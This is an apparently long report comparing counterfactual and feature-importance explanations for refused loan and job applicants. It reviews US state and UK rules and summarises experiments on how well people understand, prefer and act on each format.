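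The draft also contained a version of the CFPB's withdrawn position on opaque models. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, reads the draft to mean that an employer would break the rules if it could not give the principal reasons for an unfavourable output. On that reading, employers could no longer use a hiring tool if its vendor could not supply those reasons.

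Business groups objected to a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that people who obtain their scores could use them to work out how a model operates. Crenshaw wanted organisations to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted final rules, so the August wording on principal reasons may have changed.

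Lenders in Colorado will be able to send a single notice if the federal one also meets the state's requirements, and they may add a short statement about the system and the applicant's rights. A list of reason codes that doesn't mention the system's role would not meet those requirements. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks will have to show customers all the data their AI used to refuse a loan. Customers should then be able to spot a missed payment that was someone else's, whatever the format of the explanation.

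California's consumer privacy rules come closer to requiring an account of the model itself. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), people can ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters and output, and how the business used that output. The parameters of the made-up lender's one-line rule would tell an applicant a great deal, but a business that used a neural network would need to provide some kind of summary. As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, the rules prescribe neither feature-importance scores nor a counterfactual.

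But California's rules reach fewer decisions than Colorado's. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, and only if the system substantially replaces human judgment. If a loan officer understands the score, reviews it with the rest of the file and has the authority to overrule it, a refused applicant would have no claim to an explanation under California's rules. Colorado's could still apply if the score affected the officer's decision.

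## Which format do people understand better?

Experiments do not consistently show that people understand one format better than the other. This matters to lenders because the law leaves them some choice of format, and they might reasonably pick the one people understand better. People have predicted a system's decisions slightly better with counterfactuals than with no explanation, but not clearly better than with other explanations. In a 2025 loan experiment, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP scores. The largest difference so far is between two kinds of counterfactual, with people doing much better when given ranges than when given single values.

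### What the experiments measure

Researchers who say they are testing understanding may measure any of several things:

- Prediction: participants see a new case and say what the system will decide.
- Decision accuracy: participants make the decision themselves with the system's help, and the researchers compare it with what really happened.
- Reliance: the researchers count how often participants follow the system's answer.
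- Self-rated understanding, satisfaction and trust: participants fill in a questionnaire.

Asking people to predict a system's decisions is the most direct test of whether they understand it. Suppose the made-up lender's applicant has read only that an income of 50,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant might well predict a refusal for someone with an income of 45,000, a debt of 10,000 and no missed payments, but that person scores 55 and gets the loan.

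An explanation can improve one measure of people's understanding without improving another. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Cheng and others on college admissions, in which feature-importance scores helped people predict the system's behaviour but did not make them feel they understood it better. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others, people who saw a model's overall feature weights predicted its output more accurately but were worse at noticing its mistakes.

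*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes a test of a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. People who received rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative said they understood the app better than people who received no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

More reliance is an improvement only if the system is right. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was correct.

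### Predicting what the system will do

Warren and colleagues ran their own experiment with 127 online participants and an invented app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, sex, and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants predicted the app's answer for 40 people and saw the correct answer with an explanation each time. They then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

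One group received counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the alcohol limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another received causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he drank 5 units. A control group learned only that he was over the limit.

| | Counterfactual | Causal sentence | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
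| Satisfaction score | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust score | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals significantly improved participants' predictions compared with no explanation, but by less than five percentage points in a task where guessing would get about half the answers right. No other difference in prediction accuracy was significant, including the one between counterfactuals and causal sentences. Participants given counterfactuals were significantly more satisfied with the explanations and trusted the app more than those given causal sentences, but neither group differed significantly from the control group on satisfaction or trust.

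The causal sentence names one feature and gives no weights, so it resembles the principal reason given to American applicants more than a SHAP explanation. The experiment therefore suggests that applicants may find a bare reason unsatisfying, but it provides little evidence about feature-importance scores.

An earlier experiment by Wang and others compared counterfactuals with feature importance. As VanNostrand and colleagues summarise it, both formats improved people's understanding of a system that predicted reoffending, by similar amounts. When the system predicted forest type, counterfactuals made people feel they understood the system better, but neither format improved their performance.

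Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, made a newer comparison using house prices. They randomly divided 236 online participants into four groups, which received no explanation, SHAP scores, single-value counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals, which give ranges. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less. Everyone completed three rounds:

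1. Participants saw 20 houses with the model's price and the explanation, and estimated the true price. The interval group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations. The SHAP and single-value groups were not.
2. Participants saw 20 more houses without the model's price or an explanation, and estimated both the true price and the price the model would give. No group did significantly better than another.
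3. For each of 30 houses, participants chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. The interval group chose the model significantly more often than the group without explanations, but only when all ten features of the house were visible.

The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that they "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations", because Röber and colleagues report no significant differences between the formats. In the first round, the estimated improvements over no explanation were 0.16 for intervals, 0.12 for single values and 0.10 for SHAP on the same standardised scale. Only the improvement for intervals was statistically significant, but that test compared intervals with no explanation, not with the other formats.

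The first round also probably did not measure understanding. Participants could see the model's price, so they could do fairly well by staying close to it, without knowing how the model worked. The interval group may have trusted that price more, which would fit its behaviour in the third round. The second round directly tested whether people had learned how the model behaved, and no format helped there.

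Following the model was usually sensible in this experiment, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But the researchers did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the interval group would have followed an inaccurate model as readily.

### Ranges and single values

VanNostrand and colleagues found a much larger advantage for ranges. They asked 252 people to imagine that a lender had refused their loan application. Half received single-value counterfactuals and half received ranges within which every application would succeed. In 12 questions, participants then had to pick the change most likely to win approval, predict the decision on a new application, or say which feature of an approved application was riskiest to change.

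The group with ranges answered an average of 9.24 of the 12 questions correctly, compared with 5.46 for the group with single values. They also rated their understanding higher, at 18.3 out of 25 compared with 13.5, and were more confident, more satisfied and more trusting. In this experiment, people who felt they understood more also tended to have a better understanding.

The questions themselves account for part of the gap. Suppose the made-up lender tells its applicant that an income of 45,000 and a debt of 5,000 would have been enough. The applicant can't tell from this whether an income of 47,000 and a debt of 3,000 would also have been enough, but could if the explanation said "an income of at least 45,000 and a debt of no more than 5,000."

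Of the 125 participants shown single values, 45 said they judged whether a new application was close to the one in the explanation. This can mislead them, because a nearby application may fall just on the other side of the threshold. Of the 127 shown ranges, 59 said they checked whether the new values fell inside them.

Applicants need answers to such questions, so this is an advantage over single values. But the experiment had no group with SHAP scores and none without an explanation, so it cannot show that ranges beat feature importance. The range itself also may not be what helps. VanNostrand and colleagues cite an earlier loan experiment by Bove and others, in which several single-value counterfactuals improved understanding more than just one did. Both ranges and multiple counterfactuals give people more information about where the threshold lies.

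People still found the advice strange when they had more information. In written comments, 69 of the 252 participants were confused about why the system had chosen particular values. For example, some explanations recommended asking for a larger loan, and a few participants suspected that the lender was "predatory". They understood what to change but wanted to know why the lender's rule made sense, which neither format explains.

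### The format that feels easier

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 online participants to approve or refuse eight loan applications. One group worked alone, one saw an AI system's answer with its confidence and accuracy, and four also received an explanation. The four explanation formats were SHAP scores, shown as a bar chart; counterfactuals, shown as three altered applications from the DiCE program; similar past applications; and if-then rules.

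Participants rated SHAP explanations significantly easier to understand than counterfactuals (p = 0.015, meaning a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time if the formats were equally easy).

The easier format did not lead to better decisions. Cau and Spano required a p-value below 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Neither format improved accuracy by that standard, though counterfactuals came closer (p = 0.0149) than SHAP (p = 0.0349).

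A follow-up analysis separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. The researchers emphasise that counterfactuals made people rely more on correct predictions and find those cases less demanding. The accuracy figures suggest that counterfactuals were more useful when the AI was wrong. If the coefficients have their usual meaning, counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4 in those cases and hardly changed them when the AI was right. Cau and Spano had not planned this analysis as a test of their hypotheses, so somebody would need to repeat it before a lender relied on it.

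In a 2025 study by Xuan and others, people found counterfactuals less understandable than feature importance, but the explanations that seemed easy were also more misleading. This may be because people overestimate how well they understand a simple-looking list. For example, a reader can quickly see which bar in a SHAP chart is longest, but may not notice that its length depends on a baseline.

### Which format people prefer

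Ramon and colleagues measured preference in two experiments with US respondents, 216 in the first and 960 in the second. In each comparison, respondents saw a counterfactual and a ranked list of important features, both explaining a decision about a fictional person, and chose the one they would prefer in that person's place.

Preferences depended on the decision:

- For targeted adverts, people preferred a list of the features that had led to the advert.
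- For approved loans, they preferred lists of features to counterfactuals.
- For refused loans, they had no significant preference.

Ramon and colleagues had predicted this pattern from research showing that people prefer to think about what did happen and about positive outcomes. A counterfactual for an approved loan describes how the applicant could have been refused, which few people want to read, while one for a refused loan describes how they could have been approved.

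Respondents also generally preferred explanations with six features to those with three. Designers of counterfactual programs usually try to change as few features as possible, but people may not like the shortest explanations best. However, choosing an explanation for a fictional person differs from reading about one's own refusal, and the experiments did not test whether respondents understood the explanations they chose.

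### Perceived justice

An explanation can also affect whether people think a decision was just. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues studied this with four styles of explanation in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018). In a car insurance example, the feature-importance explanation used plus and minus signs to show how much each fact affected the driver's predicted chance of an accident. The counterfactual explanation said that the driver would have qualified for the cheapest price if no more than 10% of their driving had been at night. The other two described a similar past customer or gave statistics about people of the same age, sex and so on.

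In an experiment with 325 people, each participant saw either one style of explanation or none. The situation, such as a loan or a frozen bank account, affected their judgments so much that it obscured any effect of the style. Another 65 people read about someone whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. The style made a clear difference only in this second group.

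VanNostrand and colleagues read these results as favouring counterfactuals, though with a smaller effect than that of the situation. Binns and colleagues themselves conclude that there may be no best approach. The larger experiment is closer to real life, because a refused applicant normally gets one letter and has nothing to compare it with.

The researchers also interviewed 19 people, whose comments suggest that the two formats let people judge different things. One thought a loan refusal was fair because the applicant had learned that a higher income or a smaller loan would have been enough. Feature-importance scores would not have shown whether the applicant had a realistic alternative. Another found exact thresholds arbitrary and asked, "why is it so specific?" A third, looking at feature-importance scores, accepted that existing debts were relevant but thought their weight, which a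 counterfactual would not have revealed, was "kinda out of proportion".

Using both formats may therefore help. According to VanNostrand and colleagues, separate experiments by Schoeffer and others and by Yurrita and others found that people judged decisions fairest when the explanation combined feature importance with counterfactuals. Higher perceived fairness is welcome only if the decisions are fair, since an unfair lender could also benefit from applicants feeling well treated.

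### Deciding about somebody else

Professionals often see a system's score before they make a decision. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, simulated this with pretrial detention, where a US judge considers whether a defendant is likely to commit a crime before trial. Their 559 participants were online workers, not judges. Each estimated the risk for 30 real defendants, and the researchers compared the estimates with what the defendants later did.

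A model trained on the same data was more accurate than the participants. The table shows how far each kind of help closed the accuracy gap between unaided participants and the model.

| What participants saw | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The model's score alone | 56% |
| Score and full SHAP lists | 54% |
| Score and only the top SHAP feature in each direction | 47% |
| Score and three counterfactuals that could change any feature | 45% |
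| Score and three counterfactuals limited to three features | 38% |

No explanation significantly improved on the bare score. Participants nevertheless rated most of the explanations as moderately useful or better.

The formats may have helped with other tasks. Only the group with unrestricted counterfactuals could tell how accurate the model had been on the cases they saw, and only the group with full SHAP lists could tell how fairly it had treated Black and white defendants. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the formats serve different goals. That is plausible, but they tested five groups on several such abilities, so one or two isolated successes could be due to chance.

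Unrestricted counterfactuals were also the only explanation that improved participants' estimates when the model was wrong. This fits the follow-up analysis by Cau and Spano, who also used three DiCE counterfactuals. One participant's comment suggests a possible reason. This person usually lowered their estimate when the counterfactual showed that the defendant's age was close to the point at which the model would have given a lower score.

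Other participants wanted reasons. One complained that the counterfactuals "told me how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Others ignored the counterfactuals because the altered defendants had far more convictions or were much older or younger.

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied 156 counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union. From October 2019 to June 2020, the counsellors used a model that predicted whether newly unemployed people would still be out of work a year later. All of them saw a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could overrule. Counsellors at three job centres also saw six features selected by SHAP, while those at three other centres did not.

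The model tended to treat a college education as a sign of higher risk, but the counsellors apparently believed the opposite. Wan and colleagues inferred this belief from the centres without SHAP, where counsellors often lowered the rating of people with a college education.

The researchers then examined 5,728 cases that the model had rated high-risk. When the six features did not include college education, counsellors who saw the features were about 3.5 percentage points less accurate than counsellors who did not see them. When the features did include it, accuracy fell by a further 10 points, mostly because of cases in which counsellors overruled the model. Showing college education also made counsellors less confident when they overruled the model and more confident when they accepted its rating.

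Wan and colleagues think the display drew attention to the disputed feature and away from others that mattered. If a professional's belief is right and the model is wrong, the same conflict might improve decisions. The trial had only six job centres, so some of the difference could be due to the centres themselves. Still, unlike the online experiments, it involved professionals making real decisions.

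None of the counsellors received counterfactuals. A counterfactual such as "without a college education, this person would have been rated medium-risk" would probably have provoked the same disagreement. A counterfactual about age alone might have avoided it, but the counsellor would not have learned that education had worsened the person's rating.

### Why the results conflict

These experiments use the same names for very different explanations. Warren and colleagues' counterfactual was one short sentence about John's drinking, while Cau and Spano's was a table of three altered loan applications. People may have found the table hard because it was long rather than because it was counterfactual, and SHAP had the advantage of being shown as a chart.

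Layout alone may matter less than length. VanNostrand and colleagues presented the same counterfactuals as a table of numbers, as sentences or as a diagram, and found no significant effect on understanding. The format did affect how long people took to answer the questions, which was 8.2 minutes with sentences and 6.0 with diagrams.

The features in the explanation matter too. Warren and colleagues found that people predicted the app's answers more accurately when the question concerned sex or a full stomach than when it concerned weight or time spent drinking. With practice, they improved only on the features with two possible values. This was true whatever explanation they received. Applicants may therefore understand a sentence about whether they missed a payment more easily than one about their income, in either format.

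The formats sometimes hardly differ. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) compared counterfactual and causal explanations of smart-home behaviour in a study of 17 participants recruited through personal contacts. In a scene where nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, the two explanations differed only in wording.

The test question can also determine which format appears better. People who have read a counterfactual can copy the answer from it when asked which change would have secured a loan, and people with SHAP scores can do the same when asked which feature lowered the score most. Asking people to predict new decisions is a fairer test because neither format contains the answer, and in that test the differences have been small or absent. Most of these experiments had only about 40 to 60 people in each group, too few to detect a small difference reliably, so one team may find a significant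 effect where another finds none.

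## Which format serves a refused applicant better?

In the most direct experiments on this question, participants reapplied successfully about as often with counterfactuals as with principal reasons. When the counterfactual's advice clashed with the applicant's circumstances, it led to slower plans than a plain list of reasons. Most participants still preferred the counterfactual.

### Reapplying for an internship

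Upadhyay and colleagues asked online participants to act as career counsellors for students whom employers had turned down for internships. Participants saw a student's CV, which rated four skills from zero to five stars, and the hiring manager's explanation for the refusal. They then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star to a skill. The students were short of money and might lose their homes, so the chosen courses had to get them accepted in as few semesters as possible.

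The counterfactual showed the nearest set of star ratings that would have won the internship. The principal-reasons explanation listed three skills to improve, in order of importance. The decisions came from a simple formula that gave the four skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula did not include the timetable, just as a lender's model does not include an applicant's sick parent.

Seven combinations of courses would lead to acceptance. With an "aligned" timetable, students could complete any of them, including the one in the counterfactual, in two semesters. With a "misaligned" timetable, the counterfactual's combination took three semesters, and only one of the others still took two. The misaligned timetable also delayed courses in the first skill on the list of principal reasons, so participants could not simply follow that list either.

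The researchers analysed data from 100 participants in each of the first two experiments and 102 in the third, after excluding people who failed attention checks. Each experiment compared principal reasons with one other format, and every participant used both. The semester figures cover only accepted plans.

| Experiment | Format | Plans accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
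| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Principal reasons | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Importance bars | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Principal reasons | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Principal reasons | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

Upadhyay and colleagues expected one counterfactual to produce more acceptances than principal reasons, since anyone who copied its courses was certain to succeed. The difference in acceptances in the first experiment was small and not significant (r = 0.06, on a scale where 0.1 is a small effect, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large). Under the misaligned timetable, counterfactuals led to slower plans, and the difference was large (r = 0.61). Accepted plans took either two or three semesters, so roughly nine in ten of those made with a counterfactual took three, compared with about half of those made with principal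 reasons. Under the aligned timetable, counterfactuals were slightly faster (r = 0.38).

On these averages, counterfactuals would be slower overall if more than about one in six applicants had a conflict of this kind. The researchers consider the misaligned timetable more realistic because no model can include everything that matters in a person's life. That is plausible, but they built each misaligned timetable to make the counterfactual a slow choice, and nobody knows how often real advice conflicts this badly with an applicant's circumstances.

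The second experiment replaced the counterfactual with an unnumbered bar for each skill, whose length showed the skill's weight in the formula. This extra information did not significantly raise acceptance (r = 0.13), and plans were slightly slower under the misaligned timetable (r = 0.27). Some participants pursued the skill with the longest bar even though its courses came late. The slowdown was significant only among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, perhaps because they studied the bars more closely.

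In the third experiment, participants who saw two counterfactuals got many more students accepted than they did with principal reasons (r = 0.51). But when neither counterfactual fitted the timetable, their successful plans were much slower (r = 0.75). When the timetable suited only one of the two, participants mostly chose that one and averaged 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for principal reasons (r = 0.44). A second counterfactual therefore helps with speed if it offers a route the person can use.

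Upadhyay and colleagues treat speed as the better measure of what the students needed. But more than a quarter of the plans made with principal reasons in the third experiment failed, compared with 12% of those made with two counterfactuals, and the semester averages exclude failed plans. A student facing eviction might accept the higher risk of failure for the chance of an earlier internship, while one who can wait would probably prefer the safer plan.

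### Why a target can narrow the search

Most participants who saw a counterfactual followed its courses closely and commented mainly on getting the student accepted. Comments about principal reasons mentioned time more often. Under the misaligned timetable in the third experiment, some participants felt they had to follow one of the two counterfactuals, although a faster plan existed. Upadhyay and colleagues link this to psychological research by Celar and Byrne, which suggests that counterfactuals direct people's attention towards a goal. Here the stated goal was acceptance, so people paid less attention to speed.

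Participants given a counterfactual also had less information to help them choose a different plan. The counterfactual showed them one CV that would succeed, but not which skills mattered most. Some guessed that the skill with the largest suggested increase was the most important. The principal reasons didn't guarantee that any plan would succeed, but they showed participants which skill to try next if courses in the first came too late.

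The experiments can't distinguish between these two explanations. The payments are weak evidence that people fixed on the target too readily. Participants earned five cents for an accepted two-semester plan and one cent for an accepted three-semester plan, so trying a faster plan earned more on average if it had more than a one-in-five chance of being accepted. But with so little money involved, participants may have wanted to avoid failing the student.

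The made-up lender's applicant could have the same problem. Suppose they have 10,000 in savings but can't work longer hours because they look after young children. A letter that says only "with an income of 50,000, you would have received the loan" might make them give up. A list of "income, missed payments, debt" might prompt them to clear the debt with their savings, which would be enough to get the loan. But the list doesn't show how much they would have to repay. If they repaid 6,000 and kept the rest, they would score 46 and the lender would refuse them again. Upadhyay and colleagues did not test a letter that gives both the list and the counterfactual.

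### When a list of reasons works less well

The principal reasons in these experiments were skills ranked by their weight in the formula. Every course added one star, so the first skill on the list always gave the most progress per course. American lenders usually rank features by the applicant's shortfalls instead, and a large shortfall in income doesn't mean extra income is the easiest way to gain points. A real refusal letter might therefore guide people less well than the lists in these experiments did.

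The formula also let a student make up for weakness in one skill with strength in another. Many public benefits instead have several rules, any one of which can disqualify an applicant. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives the example of a family applying for public housing in the United States. Their assets exceed the $100,000 limit, and they also own a home they could live in. A language model's explanation of the refusal mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the agency would still refuse them because of the home.

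Arunkumar V examined seven sets of rules, four for access to computer systems and three for US benefits. In six of them, when several reasons for refusal applied at once, resolving only one almost never changed the decision. A valid counterfactual avoids this problem because it has to remove every obstacle to approval. A complete list of reasons also avoids it, but naming only the most important reason does not.

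In the three benefit systems, 45% to 86% of refusals with several reasons left the applicant no realistic way to qualify. These percentages count possible combinations of facts, not real applicants. Neither format can help such applicants reapply successfully, though an accurate list might still help them challenge a mistake.

The study also tested explanations by 20 language models, without human readers. When several reasons applied, explanations that fully covered only one mentioned enough facts to make approval possible in 49% of cases, compared with 75% for those that covered two or more. Even when an explanation did so, the reader would have to work out which changes to make.

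### Reactions to five refusals

How people feel about a refusal may affect whether they apply again at all. Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People’s Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, asked 138 people to imagine that AI systems at five banks had refused them a home loan. Just over half had applied for a bank loan in real life. They read the five letters in random order:

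- One gave no explanation.
- Two gave a reason, either an insufficient bank balance or an insufficient monthly income.
- Two suggested a change, saying that the chance of approval would be higher with 10% more income or a loan 10% smaller.

After each letter, participants rated five things from 1 to 5: whether they would know what to do next time (actionability), whether they would recommend the bank for a home loan (attractiveness), the fairness of the decision, the quality of the explanation (informational justice) and the fairness of the procedure (procedural justice). The table shows the average ratings, calculated from the study's regression results.

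| Measure | No explanation | Reason | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 1.71 | 3.12 | 3.75 |
| Attractiveness of the bank | 2.04 | 2.72 | 3.10 |
| Fairness | 2.08 | 2.97 | 3.29 |
| Informational justice | 1.69 | 2.90 | 3.32 |
| Procedural justice | 2.42 | 3.08 | 3.18 |

Suggested changes did significantly better than reasons on every measure, but most of the improvement came from giving any explanation at all. A short reason raised the fairness rating by 0.89 points, and a suggestion added another 0.32.

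The letters differ from both of the main formats. The suggestions promised only a better chance of approval, and each reason was closer to a single principal reason than to SHAP scores. Participants also saw an old version of one reason by mistake. It cited the bank balance, but the researchers had meant it to cite the loan amount, to match one of the suggestions.

Reading five letters in a row may also have made the differences between them more noticeable, as comparing several explanations seems to have done in Binns and colleagues' experiments. Langer and Valera add that the suggestions contained more information than the reasons, so people may have liked the detail rather than the chance to act on it.

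Participants rated the suggestion to ask for a smaller loan 0.39 points more actionable than the suggestion to raise their income, but it made the bank 0.20 points less attractive. The two suggestions did not differ significantly on the other three measures. Participants were imagining that they needed the money to buy a house, so asking for less could defeat the purpose of applying, even if it was easy to do.

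People's first reaction to the refusal may also affect how they judge the advice. *AIの判定に対する初期の受容態度がアルゴリズミック・リコースにおけるユーザ認識に及ぼす影響* (Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima, 2026), a Japanese study of 534 people in an imagined car-loan application, found that those who initially rejected the decision considered the advice less reasonable and less actionable. Some came to accept the decision when they felt the advice explained the lender's criteria or offered a realistic plan. A list of principal reasons can also give information about those criteria.

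### Feasibility and satisfaction

Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, studied what makes people satisfied with a counterfactual. They analysed ratings of 30 examples from 196 of 206 participants. In one example, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education learns that she must get a bachelor's degree to earn an above-average salary. Participants rated their overall satisfaction with each explanation, along with seven qualities of it.

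Feasibility (whether the suggested changes were realistic) and trust (the belief that they would work) were the strongest predictors of satisfaction. If the other ratings stayed the same, an extra point for either was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction on a six-point scale. Completeness came next, at 0.17. All seven ratings together accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction, and the five other than feasibility and trust accounted for 58%.

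These figures don't show how much a lender could raise satisfaction by giving more feasible advice. People who liked an explanation tended to rate it highly on most qualities, so the effect of each quality is hard to isolate. Fairness, for example, hardly mattered in the calculation, yet every explanation that people rated as unfair also had low satisfaction. The raters also could not check whether the suggested changes would work. They saw only counterfactuals, so the study doesn't compare them with feature-importance scores.

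Feasibility also seems to have mattered in the internship experiments, where counterfactuals did badly when the advice didn't suit the student. But Domnich and colleagues' raters had to guess what was feasible for an imaginary person. The interviewers in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) instead looked for each participant's own limits. For example, if a participant preferred raising their income from $5,000 to $5,500 over cutting their requested loan from $10,000 to $9,000, the interviewer would raise the income target step by step until the participant preferred the smaller loan.

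Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants directly, which is simpler. They cite a 2024 study by Koh and others in which ruling out certain changes made people less frustrated, while prioritizing features took more mental effort. People may also see a process as fairer when they are asked for their views, whether or not the advice improves.

### Preferred and effective formats

In each of the three internship experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the other format to principal reasons (74% for one counterfactual, 76% for the bars and 75% for two counterfactuals). People liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals and found the bars quick to read. Those who preferred principal reasons often valued their flexibility, and one said the reasons felt "more like advice".

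Only the two counterfactuals raised acceptance significantly, so people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. How the researchers asked the question may have widened the gap. They showed participants a CV and both formats but no timetable, and principal reasons had been most useful when the timetable caused problems. Participants also knew how many of their plans had succeeded in total, but not how many with each format. Upadhyay and colleagues also suggest that a list takes more thought to turn into a plan, and people often dislike explanations that require effort.

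A lender that asked its customers which format they liked would therefore probably choose counterfactuals, without learning whether these got more people approved.

### Evidence from real applicants

Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed people who had recently applied for jobs through an Australian website. Only 29% said an employer had explained an unsuccessful application. When asked to choose one type of content for an explanation, 39% chose how their profile would need to change, 26% the main factors the employer had used, and 24% the characteristics of the successful applicants.

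This seems to favour counterfactuals. But when answering an earlier open question about what an explanation should contain, 53% of the same people wanted to know why they had been unsuccessful, and 27% wanted to know how to improve. Thirteen people asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". A counterfactual chosen because it is easy to act on might not satisfy them, even if it is accurate.

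Only 141 of the nearly 13,000 people the website emailed completed the survey, so those with strong feelings about rejection may be overrepresented. Just over 40% of respondents said they would not apply again to an employer that had given them no explanation. If people act as they say, whether an employer sends an explanation may affect second applications more than the explanation's format does.

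The survey and the experiments leave out most of what happens between a refusal and a second application. The internship participants always submitted a plan, and the courses always improved the student's skills as promised. Real applicants may never reapply, or may fail to find the better-paid job. They also know their own lives, so someone who can't work longer hours will see at once that advice to earn more is useless, and may look for another route sooner than a participant planning for a fictional student would. But someone who urgently needs a loan may stick to a definite target even more than the participants did.

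Upadhyay and colleagues argue that their negative results are more likely to hold in real life than their positive ones, because real applicants have more circumstances that the algorithm doesn't take into account. The experiments show that a true counterfactual can leave people worse off than a list of reasons, but not how often this happens to borrowers or job applicants.

No published field trial seems to have compared the two formats. A lender could run one by randomly assigning refused applicants to receive different letters and comparing the share of each group, including people who never reapplied, that got a loan within, say, two years. An American lender, which already has to give applicants the principal reasons, could add a counterfactual to half of its letters. The lender would also need to track repayments, since a loan that someone can't repay hasn't served them well.

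## Why do practitioners lack guidance on choosing a format?

An organisation that has to explain a refusal has little official guidance or research to help it choose a format. British guidance describes feature-importance scores and counterfactuals in some detail, but it recommends tools of both kinds and leaves the choice to each organisation. Researchers rarely test their methods on the people who receive the explanations. Since 2021, three groups have tried to match explanation methods to purposes, but they give different answers for the same refused borrower.

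### What the British guidance says

An independent review recommended in 2017 that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), work with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to develop a framework for explaining AI decisions. Their resulting guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. *Part 2* is meant to help technical teams "select the appropriate explanation for your sector and use case".

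The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* includes a checklist. An organisation that uses a black-box model, whose workings people cannot follow, should confirm that it has considered which explanation tools are "appropriate for our use case". Later entries cover whether it has explained the importance of each variable and included counterfactual tools for exploring recourse in individual cases. A lender that ticks every box will have both formats available, but the checklist does not specify which to put first in a refusal letter, or what to do if they point to different features.

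In *Annexe 3*, the ICO lists the strengths and limitations of each tool. It says SHAP gives a fuller picture of how features influence an individual case than any other post-hoc tool, but warns that SHAP takes a lot of computation and assumes that features are independent. It considers counterfactuals suitable for decisions, such as loans, that depend on things people can change. But because many features could appear in a counterfactual, it warns that the choice of features can seem "potentially arbitrary", and it advises using counterfactuals "as one component of a more comprehensive explanation portfolio".

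These warnings are sound, but they don't cover the decisions a lender has to make. The entries on SHAP and counterfactuals don't explain how to choose a baseline or how to choose among counterfactuals. The made-up lender could follow both entries and still name either income or missed payments as the top reason, then add any of its three single-change counterfactuals.

The ICO gives firmer advice about the model itself. It says organisations that process social or demographic data should prefer an interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a linear formula, and avoid black boxes. In credit, it says, strict standards for justifying decisions largely require transparent systems. The ICO also found that some banks and insurers were increasingly using opaque "challenger" models to select features and compare results, while keeping interpretable models for decisions about customers.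 It doesn't say how many firms work this way, and its research predates a 2025 change in the law, so this is weak evidence of what lenders do now.

An interpretable model makes both formats cheap and accurate to compute, but it doesn't settle which one to send.

The guidance is also changing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the British rules on automated decisions, and the ICO put the joint guidance under review. In March 2026 it published a draft update of its separate guidance on automated decisions. According to the draft chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?*, organisations must give "a concise explanation for the rationale behind the decision about the specific person". They should also record the key decision points or the factors considered at each, and understand why the system rejected any alternatives it considered. "Factors" suggests a list of features. "Alternatives"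 refers to options the system considered, not to the changes in an applicant's circumstances that a counterfactual would describe.

The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on its draft guidance on 29 May. The guidance will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026), so a British lender that chooses a format now may have to revise its letters.

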